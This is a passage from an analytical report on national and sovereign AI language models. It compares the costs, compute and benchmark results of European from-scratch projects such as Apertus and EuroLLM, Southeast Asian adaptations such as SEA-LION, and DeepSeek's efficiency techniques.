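| EuroLLM-9B | European consortium | December 2024 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
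| Salamandra-7B | Spain | October 2024 | 52.4 | 22.7 | 33.6 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | November 2024 (first version) | 49.0 | 38.1 | 31.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2, United States | March 2025 | 77.9 | 88.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | July 2024 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 87.5 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 86.3 |

Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat every European model on all three tests, including Apertus-70B, which is nearly nine times its size and came out 14 months later. The tests are in English, which is unfair to Apertus. On a multilingual version of the knowledge test, Apertus-70B scored 62.7%, compared with 57.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 77.8% for the Llama of equal size.

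The Swiss model also trailed Llama and Qwen on knowledge about Switzerland, which its team measured with its own test in English and the four national languages. Before post-training, Apertus-70B scored 60.2%, Llama 3.1 70B 68.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 72.7%.

The developers' account suggests that the gap to Llama comes from post-training. They had not yet used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, while most rival models had been trained with it. Computing power does not explain the gap, because Meta also trained its 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two runs needed about the same number of operations. The insistence on open data is probably not the main cause either. The American non-profit Ai2 also publishes the training data for OLMo 2, which did better in English with less than half the parameters, though Ai2 did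 not aim for many languages.

Apertus is weak evidence that a government can build models close enough to the frontier to be useful. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Federico Magnolfi put it about two years behind the best American models at launch. Magnolfi leads language work at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, so he had a commercial reason to rate it more favorably. An outside test by Winkler, in *Apertus tested*, also found that it performed worse than the leading models.

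#### Translation in Ticino

Ticino is one of two Swiss cantons where Italian is an official language, so its offices translate many documents, often confidential ones. Staff may use online tools such as DeepL, but must first remove personal details by hand. Artificialy fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on translation data, and the canton runs the result in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that about 100 employees were to test it first.

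In Artificialy's own benchmark, the extra training raised Apertus-8B's score from 90% to 94%. Without it, Apertus-70B scored 92% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 91.4%. Artificialy reported no score for a Llama model given the same extra training, so the result is stronger evidence that adaptation works than that Switzerland needed its own model. The canton's other reason is more persuasive. Its previous tool used a model from the French company Mistral, which had not published its training data, and Rudi Belotti, who runs user support at the canton's computing centre, said the administration felt obliged to use ethically made software.

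#### Apertus 1.5

In July 2026 the Swiss team published Apertus 1.5, made by continuing the original models' pretraining with 2 trillion more tokens for the large model and 4 trillion for the small one, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The new version accepts images, can reason at length before answering and handles four times as much text at once. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it in a service answering residents' questions about the city, told Swissinfo that the answers were more useful but still strayed too often from the sources. Liip has not used Apertus for clients. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

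Imanol Schlag, co-lead of the Apertus project, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus was not about competing with private companies' frontier models. However, Schlag had described the first version as competitive with Meta's Llama 3 family in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026). The comparison holds for everyday language tests before post-training, where the 70-billion-parameter models scored within a point of each other, but Llama led by about eight points on factual knowledge.

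### EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM

EuroLLM achieved much more per GPU-hour. Its partners include universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh, Paris and Amsterdam and the translation company Unbabel. Two European research grants and Portugal's recovery plan funded the project, and EuroHPC gave it 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5. The partners published models with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters in 2024 and one with 22 billion in December 2025. All the models cover the 24 official EU languages and 11 others.

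The largest model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which works out to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the compute used for Apertus-70B. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) nevertheless reports that the model beat Apertus-70B on most of the paper's English tests, for instance by 50.8% to 41.9% on a harder version of the general knowledge exam. AI judges marked the answers, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above. Google's Gemma 3, a free model of similar size from March 2025, scored 66.6% on the same exam.

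In translation, EuroLLM-22B matched Google's Gemma on two benchmarks, scoring 83.9 to Gemma's 84.0 on one restricted to EU languages and 88.9 to 88.8 on the other. On a newer benchmark with longer texts, Gemma scored three points higher. This is a good result for a consortium with about 2 million chip-hours, but a ministry that needed translation and could accept Google's terms would have gained little by waiting nine months for EuroLLM.

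EuroLLM's developers raised the preview version's score on the harder knowledge exam from 43.0% to 50.8% by using a new set of training examples, without pretraining the model again. Other open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, generated many of the answers in those examples, and another model selected the best, so this was distillation, in the broad sense, from American and Chinese models. The Apertus team also used Alibaba's Qwen3 to sort its examples.

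OpenEuroLLM has more partners and more money but has produced less. It began in February 2025 with 20 organisations, led by Charles University in Prague, and a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. In May 2025 the project won 1.5 million GPU-hours on Finland's LUMI, which uses AMD chips, and planned to use them for experiments within a year (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That month it also gained a share of 3 million GPU-hours on Italy's Leonardo, which it and EuroLLM were to use to produce synthetic text in 40 languages (Unbabel, *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power*, 2025). The main award, over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, came only in December (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

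OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* scheduled the first release of models for 31 July 2026, 18 months after the project started. In March 2026 the consortium was still training models with 2 billion parameters to find the best mixture of languages. OpenEuroLLM (2026) promised a model with 8 billion parameters by "next summer" and a larger one after that. EuroLLM had published a model with more than 8 billion parameters before OpenEuroLLM existed.

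### Germany, Spain and the Netherlands

The research organisation Fraunhofer co-led OpenGPT-X, which began in January 2022 with about €14 million from the German economics ministry. The project published Teuken-7B in November 2024. The model covers all 24 official EU languages, and about half of its pretraining text was not in English. Its scores in the table are close to Salamandra's and far below those of the small Llama model Meta had released four months earlier.

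The ministry then gave about €20 million to SOOFI, a successor to OpenGPT-X. Instead of relying on a shared supercomputer, the researchers planned to rent roughly 1,000 Nvidia chips from Deutsche Telekom in Munich and train a model with about 100 billion parameters, more than Apertus-70B has. This would test whether limited access to chips had held OpenGPT-X back.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced the ALIA program in February 2024, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center did most of the work on its own machine, MareNostrum 5. The Salamandra models, with up to 7 billion parameters, came first. A base model with 40 billion parameters followed in January 2025, but it still needed post-training before an office could do much with it. ALIA concentrates on Spanish and the country's co-official languages, such as Catalan and Basque. Chavez notes that the government also wanted the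 program to strengthen ties with Latin America.

The Dutch program had the strictest data rules and was the slowest. The government announced GPT-NL in November 2023 with €13.5 million in funding, and the research organisation TNO set out to build it on Snellius, the national supercomputer, using only lawfully obtained text. The main training run did not begin until 2025. During those two years, the free models available to Dutch organisations improved several times over.

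### Aleph Alpha

Germany also had a private developer, Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company founded in 2019. It trained its own Luminous models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and sold them to public bodies and industry. In November 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million from investors including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl. The economics minister, Robert Habeck, praised it publicly. Much of the money was research funding that the company could not spend freely.

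Within a year Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete on general models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough to build a business on. The company turned to software that lets governments and firms run and check models from any supplier, and its new model, Pharia-1, had only 7 billion parameters. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025. In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian company Cohere announced that they would merge, with the Schwarz Group as a major investor. According to Chavez, the Canadian government had led one of Cohere's funding rounds, so the merger would join two companies that their governments had each backed as a national alternative.

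Aleph Alpha had more money than any of the public consortia, as well as full-time engineers and paying customers, but it still could not keep up. This was a problem because its customers could compare its model with better ones from abroad. Public projects avoid that comparison for longer because nobody has to buy their models.

### Too many small models?

Defenders of the public projects mostly do not claim that the models are the best available. Schlag defends them on the basis of legal data, control over where the model runs, freedom to work on neglected languages, and teaching. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds that few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies.

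The legal argument has held up best. Following the opt-out rules removed less than a tenth of Apertus's data, and Ticino chose the model partly because of those rules. Singapore's SEA-LION team also adapted Apertus because it could see exactly what the training data was, although the project's Leslie Teo told Swissinfo that giving up some data reduces performance. The training data is published, but its public summary is flawed: AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency overall, but only 48 for clarity in its general information section.

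Evidence of use is thinner. Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026, but that count includes automatic downloads and abandoned trials. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived versions. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. These uses are small for a project that takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and Lavrovsky accepts that people disagree about that share.

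The language argument for public models is strongest for the smallest languages. For German, French or Polish, free models from Google and Alibaba were already about as good as EuroLLM at translation, or better at most other things. No large company has much reason to collect data in Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak, but the Apertus team built a set of Romansh training examples that anyone can reuse.

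Staff gained skills, but nobody has measured how much. The CSCS engineers made fixes to the network software that now help other users, and the Swiss group trained a second version of its model. Yet a country could probably have taught many of the same people by adapting a foreign model, except for those who learned to keep 4,096 chips working together for three months.

Critics answer that Europe paid for this experience many times over. Besides the projects above, EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* describes an award of 50,000 node-hours to the European Commission's translators to train an existing model on EU documents. EuroHPC JU's *EuroDistil-Compact* describes another award of 80,000 node-hours, from August 2026, for a model with 3 billion parameters in five major languages. Worldwide, about two-thirds of the national models that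 CNAS counts as trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay published by the OECD's AI observatory, compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many copies are printed. It argues that countries should therefore share the cost of training and run the finished model separately, and it warns against spreading Europe's machines over "fragmented national silos".

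The record supports the complaint about duplication but does not show that a bigger consortium would fix it. Three institutions in Switzerland had already trained the largest of the recent models described here on one machine, Alps, while OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners were still testing mixtures of languages. That looks like a counterexample to the claim by Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, an OpenEuroLLM partner, that no single actor could match the resources needed for models of this size. OpenEuroLLM's main award is spread over four machines with different chips, and each will need some of the tuning that Alps needed.

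The computing time awarded to OpenGPT-X and AI Sweden, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM adds up to about 27 million GPU-hours. That includes 2 million GPU-hours that EuroLLM will use on the German machine Jupiter, according to the University of Edinburgh. If one team had used all of this time for a single run, with chips as fast as those in Alps and the same efficiency, the run would have reached about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is an upper limit, because LUMI and Leonardo have slower chips and some of the awards expired before others began. It is four to five times the compute of Apertus-70B and somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It is also about a seventeenth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus.

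## National models adapted from foreign open models, 2023–2026

Most governments have much less computing time than the European programs had, so many start from weights that a foreign company has trained and published, and train that model further in their own languages. The adaptation version of the claim that money is enough depends on this method.

### How adaptation works

The developer first chooses an open-weight base model with a suitable size, licence and record in the local languages. The base model's tokenizer, the fixed list of word pieces into which it splits text, also matters. If the list contains few Tamil pieces, the model has to process Tamil in tiny fragments, which makes it slower and leaves less room for the rest of a document. AI Singapore, the government-funded program behind the SEA-LION models, chose Google's Gemma 2 as a base in 2024. Gemma 2's tokenizer had more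 tokens for the region's languages and worked better than the others, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

A developer can also add local word pieces to the base model's vocabulary. The model stores one row of numbers for every token it can take as input and another for every token it can predict, so each added token needs new rows with sensible starting values. For its SEA-LION models of September 2026, AI Singapore instead kept the tokenizer of the base, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, to avoid altering layers that Nvidia had already trained. The project's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), shows that with that tokenizer, Khmer, Lao and Tamil text takes about five times as many tokens as it did with an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, and that extra training text can't fully make up for this.

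Continued pretraining is ordinary next-token training on new text, except that it starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in smaller steps. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting. As the model learns Thai or Burmese, it can lose some of its English, its programming skill or its ability to follow instructions. Developers limit this loss by mixing in the kinds of text they don't want the model to forget. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several mixtures in short runs of 10 billion tokens each. The mixture chosen for the full run of 200 billion tokens was 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code.

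For post-training, Ng and colleagues first used about 9.5 million questions with answers, mostly in English and about mathematics, code and reasoning. They then added 7.3 million more, including 5 million that Google's and Alibaba's models had generated in Southeast Asian languages. The project therefore distilled foreign models as well as building on their weights.

They also merged models by combining the weights of several versions descended from the same base. Merging can bring back lost skills without more training. In one model, training on people's preferences between answers lowered the average score on Southeast Asian tests from 58.0 to 51.3, and merging the result with an earlier version and the original base raised it to 61.8.

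### What it costs

That model started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. AI Singapore continued pretraining it on about 200 billion more tokens, which took about six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, or 9,200 GPU-hours. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many, so training the same model from scratch at the same speed would have taken about 690,000 GPU-hours. The table also includes the first SEA-LION, which AI Singapore trained from scratch.

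| | SEA-LION v1, from scratch | SEA-LION v3, adapted from Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 from scratch, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 980 billion | 200 billion | 15 trillion |
| Compute, FLOP | 4.1 × 10^22 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| GPU-hours | 135,000 (A100) | 9,200 (H100) | 690,000 (H100) |

The figure for version 1 is based on AI Singapore's report that the run took 22 days on 256 chips. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* gives 26 days, which would raise the figure to 160,000 GPU-hours.

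Post-training the adapted Llama took about 1,000 more GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole adaptation cost about $20,000, and training the base from scratch would have cost about $1.4 million. Both figures leave out trial runs.

Adapting an open model saves more compute as model size increases. The larger SEA-LION of September 2026 has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. AI Singapore used about 6,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining and roughly 2,700 for post-training. South Korea's A.X K1, which was trained from scratch and has nearly three times as many active parameters, took more than 200 times as many GPU-hours on the same type of chip.

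Computing is therefore a small part of the cost. *SEA-LION-v4.8* lists 41 contributors, and paying them for a few months would cost far more than the computing. Singapore's whole initiative, which also covered other language-model research, had a budget of S$70 million (US$52 million) when it began in December 2023.

### How many governments adapt

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) contained about 63 model projects by June 2026. Projects with a published budget needed at least $250,000 in public money to be included. CNAS could identify the base model in 25 of the projects, and 14 of those used Llama. Most of the other 11 used models from Mistral, Google or Alibaba.

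The index also includes 21 projects that trained a model from scratch, a third of its 63 model projects. CNAS elsewhere puts the share at about 40% without giving the total. That figure may be based on an older total. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's creators, counted 50 model projects in January 2026, of which 17 trained from scratch and 4 both trained from scratch and adapted a foreign model. Together these also make 21, or 42%. The 40% may instead leave out projects that don't disclose their method. A third is the safer figure for mid-2026, and it is a minimum, because some of the projects that don't disclose their method may also have trained from scratch.

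Few national AI programs used Chinese base models before 2025. By mid-2026, programs in six countries had done so. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates had used Alibaba's Qwen, which was the base for the Emirates' reasoning model K2 Think. Kazakhstan had built AlemLLM with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch partly for legal reasons. Leslie Teo, who leads the project, told Computer Weekly that it used only copyright-free text so that others could use the model safely, and that Meta had not disclosed where Llama 2's training data came from. The project also wanted more text in Southeast Asian languages, which made up 13% of its training data, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's.

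AI Singapore switched to adapting open models with version 2 of SEA-LION in 2024. *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (SCB 10X, 2025) reports that Teo later described the from-scratch model as a bet meant to prove that local data made a difference, after which building on the best open models was cheaper. The table of costs suggests a stronger reason. The first SEA-LION took about four times as much compute as the later adaptation of Llama 3.1, but the adapted model had been trained on 15 times as much text, including Meta's original training. Even a large budget might not have closed that gap, since the far more expensive Apertus-70B scored below the small, free Llama model that AI Singapore started from.

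SEA-LION's switch to models from Meta, Google and Alibaba weakened the legal argument, because those companies do not publish their training data. A later SEA-LION variant built on Apertus partly restores that argument.

Since then the project has moved to new base models about as fast as companies have released them. After Llama and Gemma 2, it used Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in 2025, and Qwen3.6 and Nemotron 3 in 2026. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes a project with variants on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus at the same time. TechNode's earlier *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) had presented the Qwen version as a break with Meta.

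AI Singapore has mostly added less training text to its SEA-LION models as the base models have improved. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports about 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining for the Gemma 3 version and about 100 billion for the Qwen3 version. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen3 base model on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists only post-training for version 4.5.

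#### Against its own bases

AI Singapore measures progress with SEA-HELM, a test suite it develops with native speakers. The suite adjusts scores for guessing, so a model that answers at random gets about 0.

| Base | Tokens added | Score of the base | Score after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 200 billion | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 200 billion | 41.5 | 61.8 |
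| Nemotron 3, 30 billion | 150 billion | 46.9 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 33.5 billion | 49.3 | 63.4 |

AI Singapore changed the tests between the 2025 paper on the Gemma and Llama versions and the 2026 report on Nemotron, so scores are comparable only between models with the same base. Adaptation improved scores every time, and the 2025 models kept their English ability. Gemma's average on a set of English tests rose from 28.9 to 35.4 after adaptation.

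The choice of base model mattered almost as much as the adaptation. Before any extra training, Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than Llama 3.1, and adapting Gemma 2 added another 14 points.

The gains were larger in languages where the base model was weak. The bigger Nemotron model's score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese and from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil, but only from 70.8 to 73.1 in Indonesian. Even after these gains, the model is still a poor tool for Burmese speakers.

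Some abilities got worse. On a test of recognising unsafe or culturally inappropriate content, the same model's score rose from 0 to 65.6 in Tamil but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino.

#### Against the leading commercial models

The best outside comparison, *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), is unflattering to SEA-LION v4. Professional translators translated existing tests into 12 Southeast Asian languages that had no version of them, and the researchers then tested SEA-LION v4, its base model Gemma 3, and five closed models. The table includes the three newest of the five closed models and covers the eight languages with the least written text, among them Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese.

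| Model | Mathematics, % correct | Science, % correct | Answering questions about a text | Translation errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4, 27 billion | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 3.8 |

SEA-LION v4 scored within about a point of Gemma 3 on every test, including those in English and in Southeast Asia's larger languages. Han and colleagues conclude that regional pretraining remains a vital strategy, but their results give little support for this, since Gemma 3, Google's free model, did about as well without it.

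The closed models were far ahead. In mathematics, SEA-LION made more than four times as many mistakes as Gemini 3.7 Flash. It clearly beat a closed model only at answering questions about a text, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost marks for paraphrasing instead of copying the exact words. The gap with the best closed models was probably even larger, because Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line and Anthropic already had a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 5.

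The comparison is harsh in some ways. Han and colleagues work at Google, which makes both Gemma and Gemini, and SEA-LION v4 is about a year older than the closed models in the table. Translated school mathematics is also a poor test of whether a model knows local customs, which SEA-HELM tries to measure. But SEA-LION's best-known SEA-HELM ranking, reported in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*, put the Qwen version first only among open-source models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, which excludes every closed model.

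Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned better when told to think in English, even when the question was in another language, especially one with little text. This helps explain the results, because a model with much better general reasoning keeps most of that advantage in Lao or Javanese, and a small model trained on more Lao text can't easily make up the difference.

*BgGPT 1.0* (2024) reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of Bulgaria's BgGPT, adapted from Gemma 2, had a higher average score on Bulgarian tests than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters or Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. It also kept most of Gemma 2's English ability. Qwen still led in mathematics, coding and logic, and Llama in general knowledge. A Bulgarian office that must run a model on its own machines could save on hardware by using BgGPT instead of a model more than twice its size.

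### How long the gain lasts

Sailor 2, another model adapted for Southeast Asia, came out in late 2024 with 20 billion parameters. Google released Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, in March 2025, and its 12-billion-parameter version did better than Sailor 2 on most tasks in tests by Han and colleagues. In the languages with the least text, the two were level in mathematics, but Gemma scored 71.5 to Sailor's 46.1 in reading comprehension and made fewer translation errors.

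One case is too few to show how long an adapted model's advantage typically lasts, and newer base models are not always better. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 46.1 on SEA-HELM, while the older Nemotron 3 of the same size scored 46.9. AI Singapore's adapted version of the older model scored 51.6. The advantage seems to last longest in Burmese and Tamil, because general models still do badly in them. In Indonesian or Vietnamese, a new general model may erase it.

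The claim therefore holds for adapted models in a narrow sense. A government can reliably improve an open model in languages its maker neglected, for a sum almost any state can afford, and run the result on its own machines. It has to repeat the work each time a better base model appears. The evidence from Southeast Asia weighs against the claim if "good enough" means as good as the closed models citizens already use. The first SEA-LION beat GPT-4 at sentiment analysis, but that exception is old and narrow.

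### What happens if the suppliers stop

An adapted model keeps working when its supplier changes policy, because the government has its own copy of the weights. The supplier can still withhold the next base model. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers foreign open models much safer to rely on than foreign closed ones, but still counts relying on them as dependence.

Continued access to foreign open models is already a practical concern for national programs. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, after safety reviews that covered biological, chemical and cyber risks. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. Llama appeared in 14 national projects in both January and June 2026, so its use seems to have stopped growing.

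Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Chile's Latam-GPT both started from Llama, and their developers will need another supplier if Meta publishes no successor. Poland already has a second supplier, because the Polish institutes behind the PLLuM family of models adapted some versions from Llama and others from models by France's Mistral (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, *PLLuM*, 2025). No other project that the index recorded in 2025 used Mistral, though BgGPT had used it before moving to Gemma 2.

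Kazakhstan may have the least freedom of these programs, because AlemLLM reportedly started from a proprietary 01.AI model that other developers cannot download. If so, updating AlemLLM depends on 01.AI's continued cooperation.

A base model can also reflect its developer's politics. Chavez notes that Taiwan began TAIDE partly to counter Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. It is uncertain how much of a base model's political slant remains after further training in another language. Singapore, Thailand and the Emirates have built on Chinese models despite this risk.

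AI Singapore limits its dependence on any one developer by adapting open models from several. It can reuse its text collections, tests and staff with each new base model, and a new adaptation takes roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. If Meta alone stopped publishing weights, the program would therefore suffer little harm as long as Google, Nvidia and others continued.

If foreign developers all stopped releasing open models, national programs could still teach older base models new languages, but the general ability of their models would barely improve while the leading models continued to advance. The programs would also lose access to new teacher models for post-training. For the SEA-LION models of September 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the teacher, an open model with 550 billion parameters that scored their answers token by token.

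Replacing the base model would then take most of the compute. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 took Alibaba about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula used for the other models, slightly more than Apertus-70B took. At the speed the Swiss achieved with Apertus, that is about 6 million GPU-hours, some 600 times what it takes to adapt a model of this kind, which AI Singapore now gets for free.

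## DeepSeek, China's catch-up and the part the state played, 2021–2026

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's leading reasoning model, o1, beat R1 on only six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek published both scores. Anyone could download V3 and R1. At the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek used for its estimate, the chip time for Switzerland's Apertus-70B would cost more than twice as much as V3's. DeepSeek's results made frontier AI look affordable to governments with a few million dollars to spend.

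DeepSeek's prices strengthened that impression. It charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to profit margins, because DeepSeek sold access at close to cost. The price gap was therefore poor evidence of what it costs to build a model.

### The effect on governments

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Chatham House's *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?* (2025) raised the prospect that other countries could now develop cheap "sovereign" AI of their own. On 28 January India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used DeepSeek to defend his government's $1.25 billion AI program against critics who thought it too small. NDTV's *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had spent $5.5 million on a very powerful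 model through "the use of brain". On 30 January, according to The Diplomat (2025), India invited companies to propose foundation models, which settled a long domestic argument about whether the country should build one.

South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, also cited DeepSeek when he pledged on 20 February to provide state support for a domestic rival to ChatGPT, Mathrubhumi reported. A French official in Paris who was involved in that month's AI summit told The Irish Times (2025) that the news from China disproved the claim that the race was over.

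These governments already wanted their own models. India had approved its program ten months earlier, and DeepSeek mainly gave its ministers an answer to critics. On an earlier visit to India, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been asked about a team with $10 million, nearly twice V3's published cost. He said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models.

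### What the $5.576 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export limits. The cluster took 3.7 days to train on each trillion tokens of text, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion. To estimate the cost, DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The table also includes R1, whose costs DeepSeek published later, using the same assumed price.

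| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

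DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 are believable. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that each chip therefore ran at about 23% of its peak speed, which is low for a large run, so if anything the run should have needed fewer GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached about 2.5 million GPU-hours from general scaling formulas alone. In March 2025 Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, still doubted the company's figures, but those for the final run have held up.

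Vaishnaw's comparison was wrong because the figure covers only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions preparatory experiments, run on a smaller model with older A100 chips, that its cost table omits. The BLOOM team had found that its final run caused only 37% of the project's carbon emissions. If the same ratio held for chip time at DeepSeek, the experiments would raise V3's bill to about $15 million, still excluding salaries.

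DeepSeek also owned its chips, so it had to buy them before it could train anything. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm that researches the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. Not all of that should be attributed to V3, since the same machines served the fund's trading, other models and DeepSeek's customers. But 20,000 chips supply about 175 million GPU-hours a year, and the runs in the table would have taken less than 2% of that, so DeepSeek's researchers had room to try many things that didn't work.

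### Where the savings came from

V3's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design. In most layers, a token passes through 8 of 256 specialised blocks, plus one block that every token uses, so training takes about as much computation as it would for an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. A common problem with such models is that the routing component sends most tokens to a few blocks. The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each block's routing score, lowering it slightly when the block was overloaded and raising it when the block was underused.

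DeepSeek also did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can ruin a model trained this way, so DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups and moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals. They first tested the method on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens. The Swiss team behind Apertus later tried a similar change and gave it up.

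The H800's slow connections were a serious problem for a model whose blocks sit on different chips. Epoch AI estimates that in a naive design, just sending tokens to their blocks would have taken more than 11 days, and all such traffic could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek limited each token to blocks on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

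Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier parts of a text. This saves memory mostly when people use the model, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than its low training cost.

Pajot describes DeepSeek as more a significant optimisation of existing technology than a revolution, and most of these methods had appeared in its earlier models. Epoch AI judged that V3 was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. A given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time, and a very good team spent roughly $5.6 million to reach a level that others had reached some months before. That fits the claim that a rich government can follow the frontier, but it is not evidence that $5.6 million would be enough to reach the frontier itself.

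A comparison with the Swiss model Apertus suggests that V3's performance depended heavily on the team. The Swiss used twice as much compute for their 70-billion-parameter model as DeepSeek used for V3, and more than twice as many GPU-hours, but it scored 69.6% on the general knowledge exam MMLU, against 88.5% for V3. Each team tested its own model, and the Swiss followed stricter data rules and covered far more languages, but those differences are unlikely to account for the 19-point gap. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, is further evidence. It has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Particle News. That is about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, almost exactly what Apertus-70B used.

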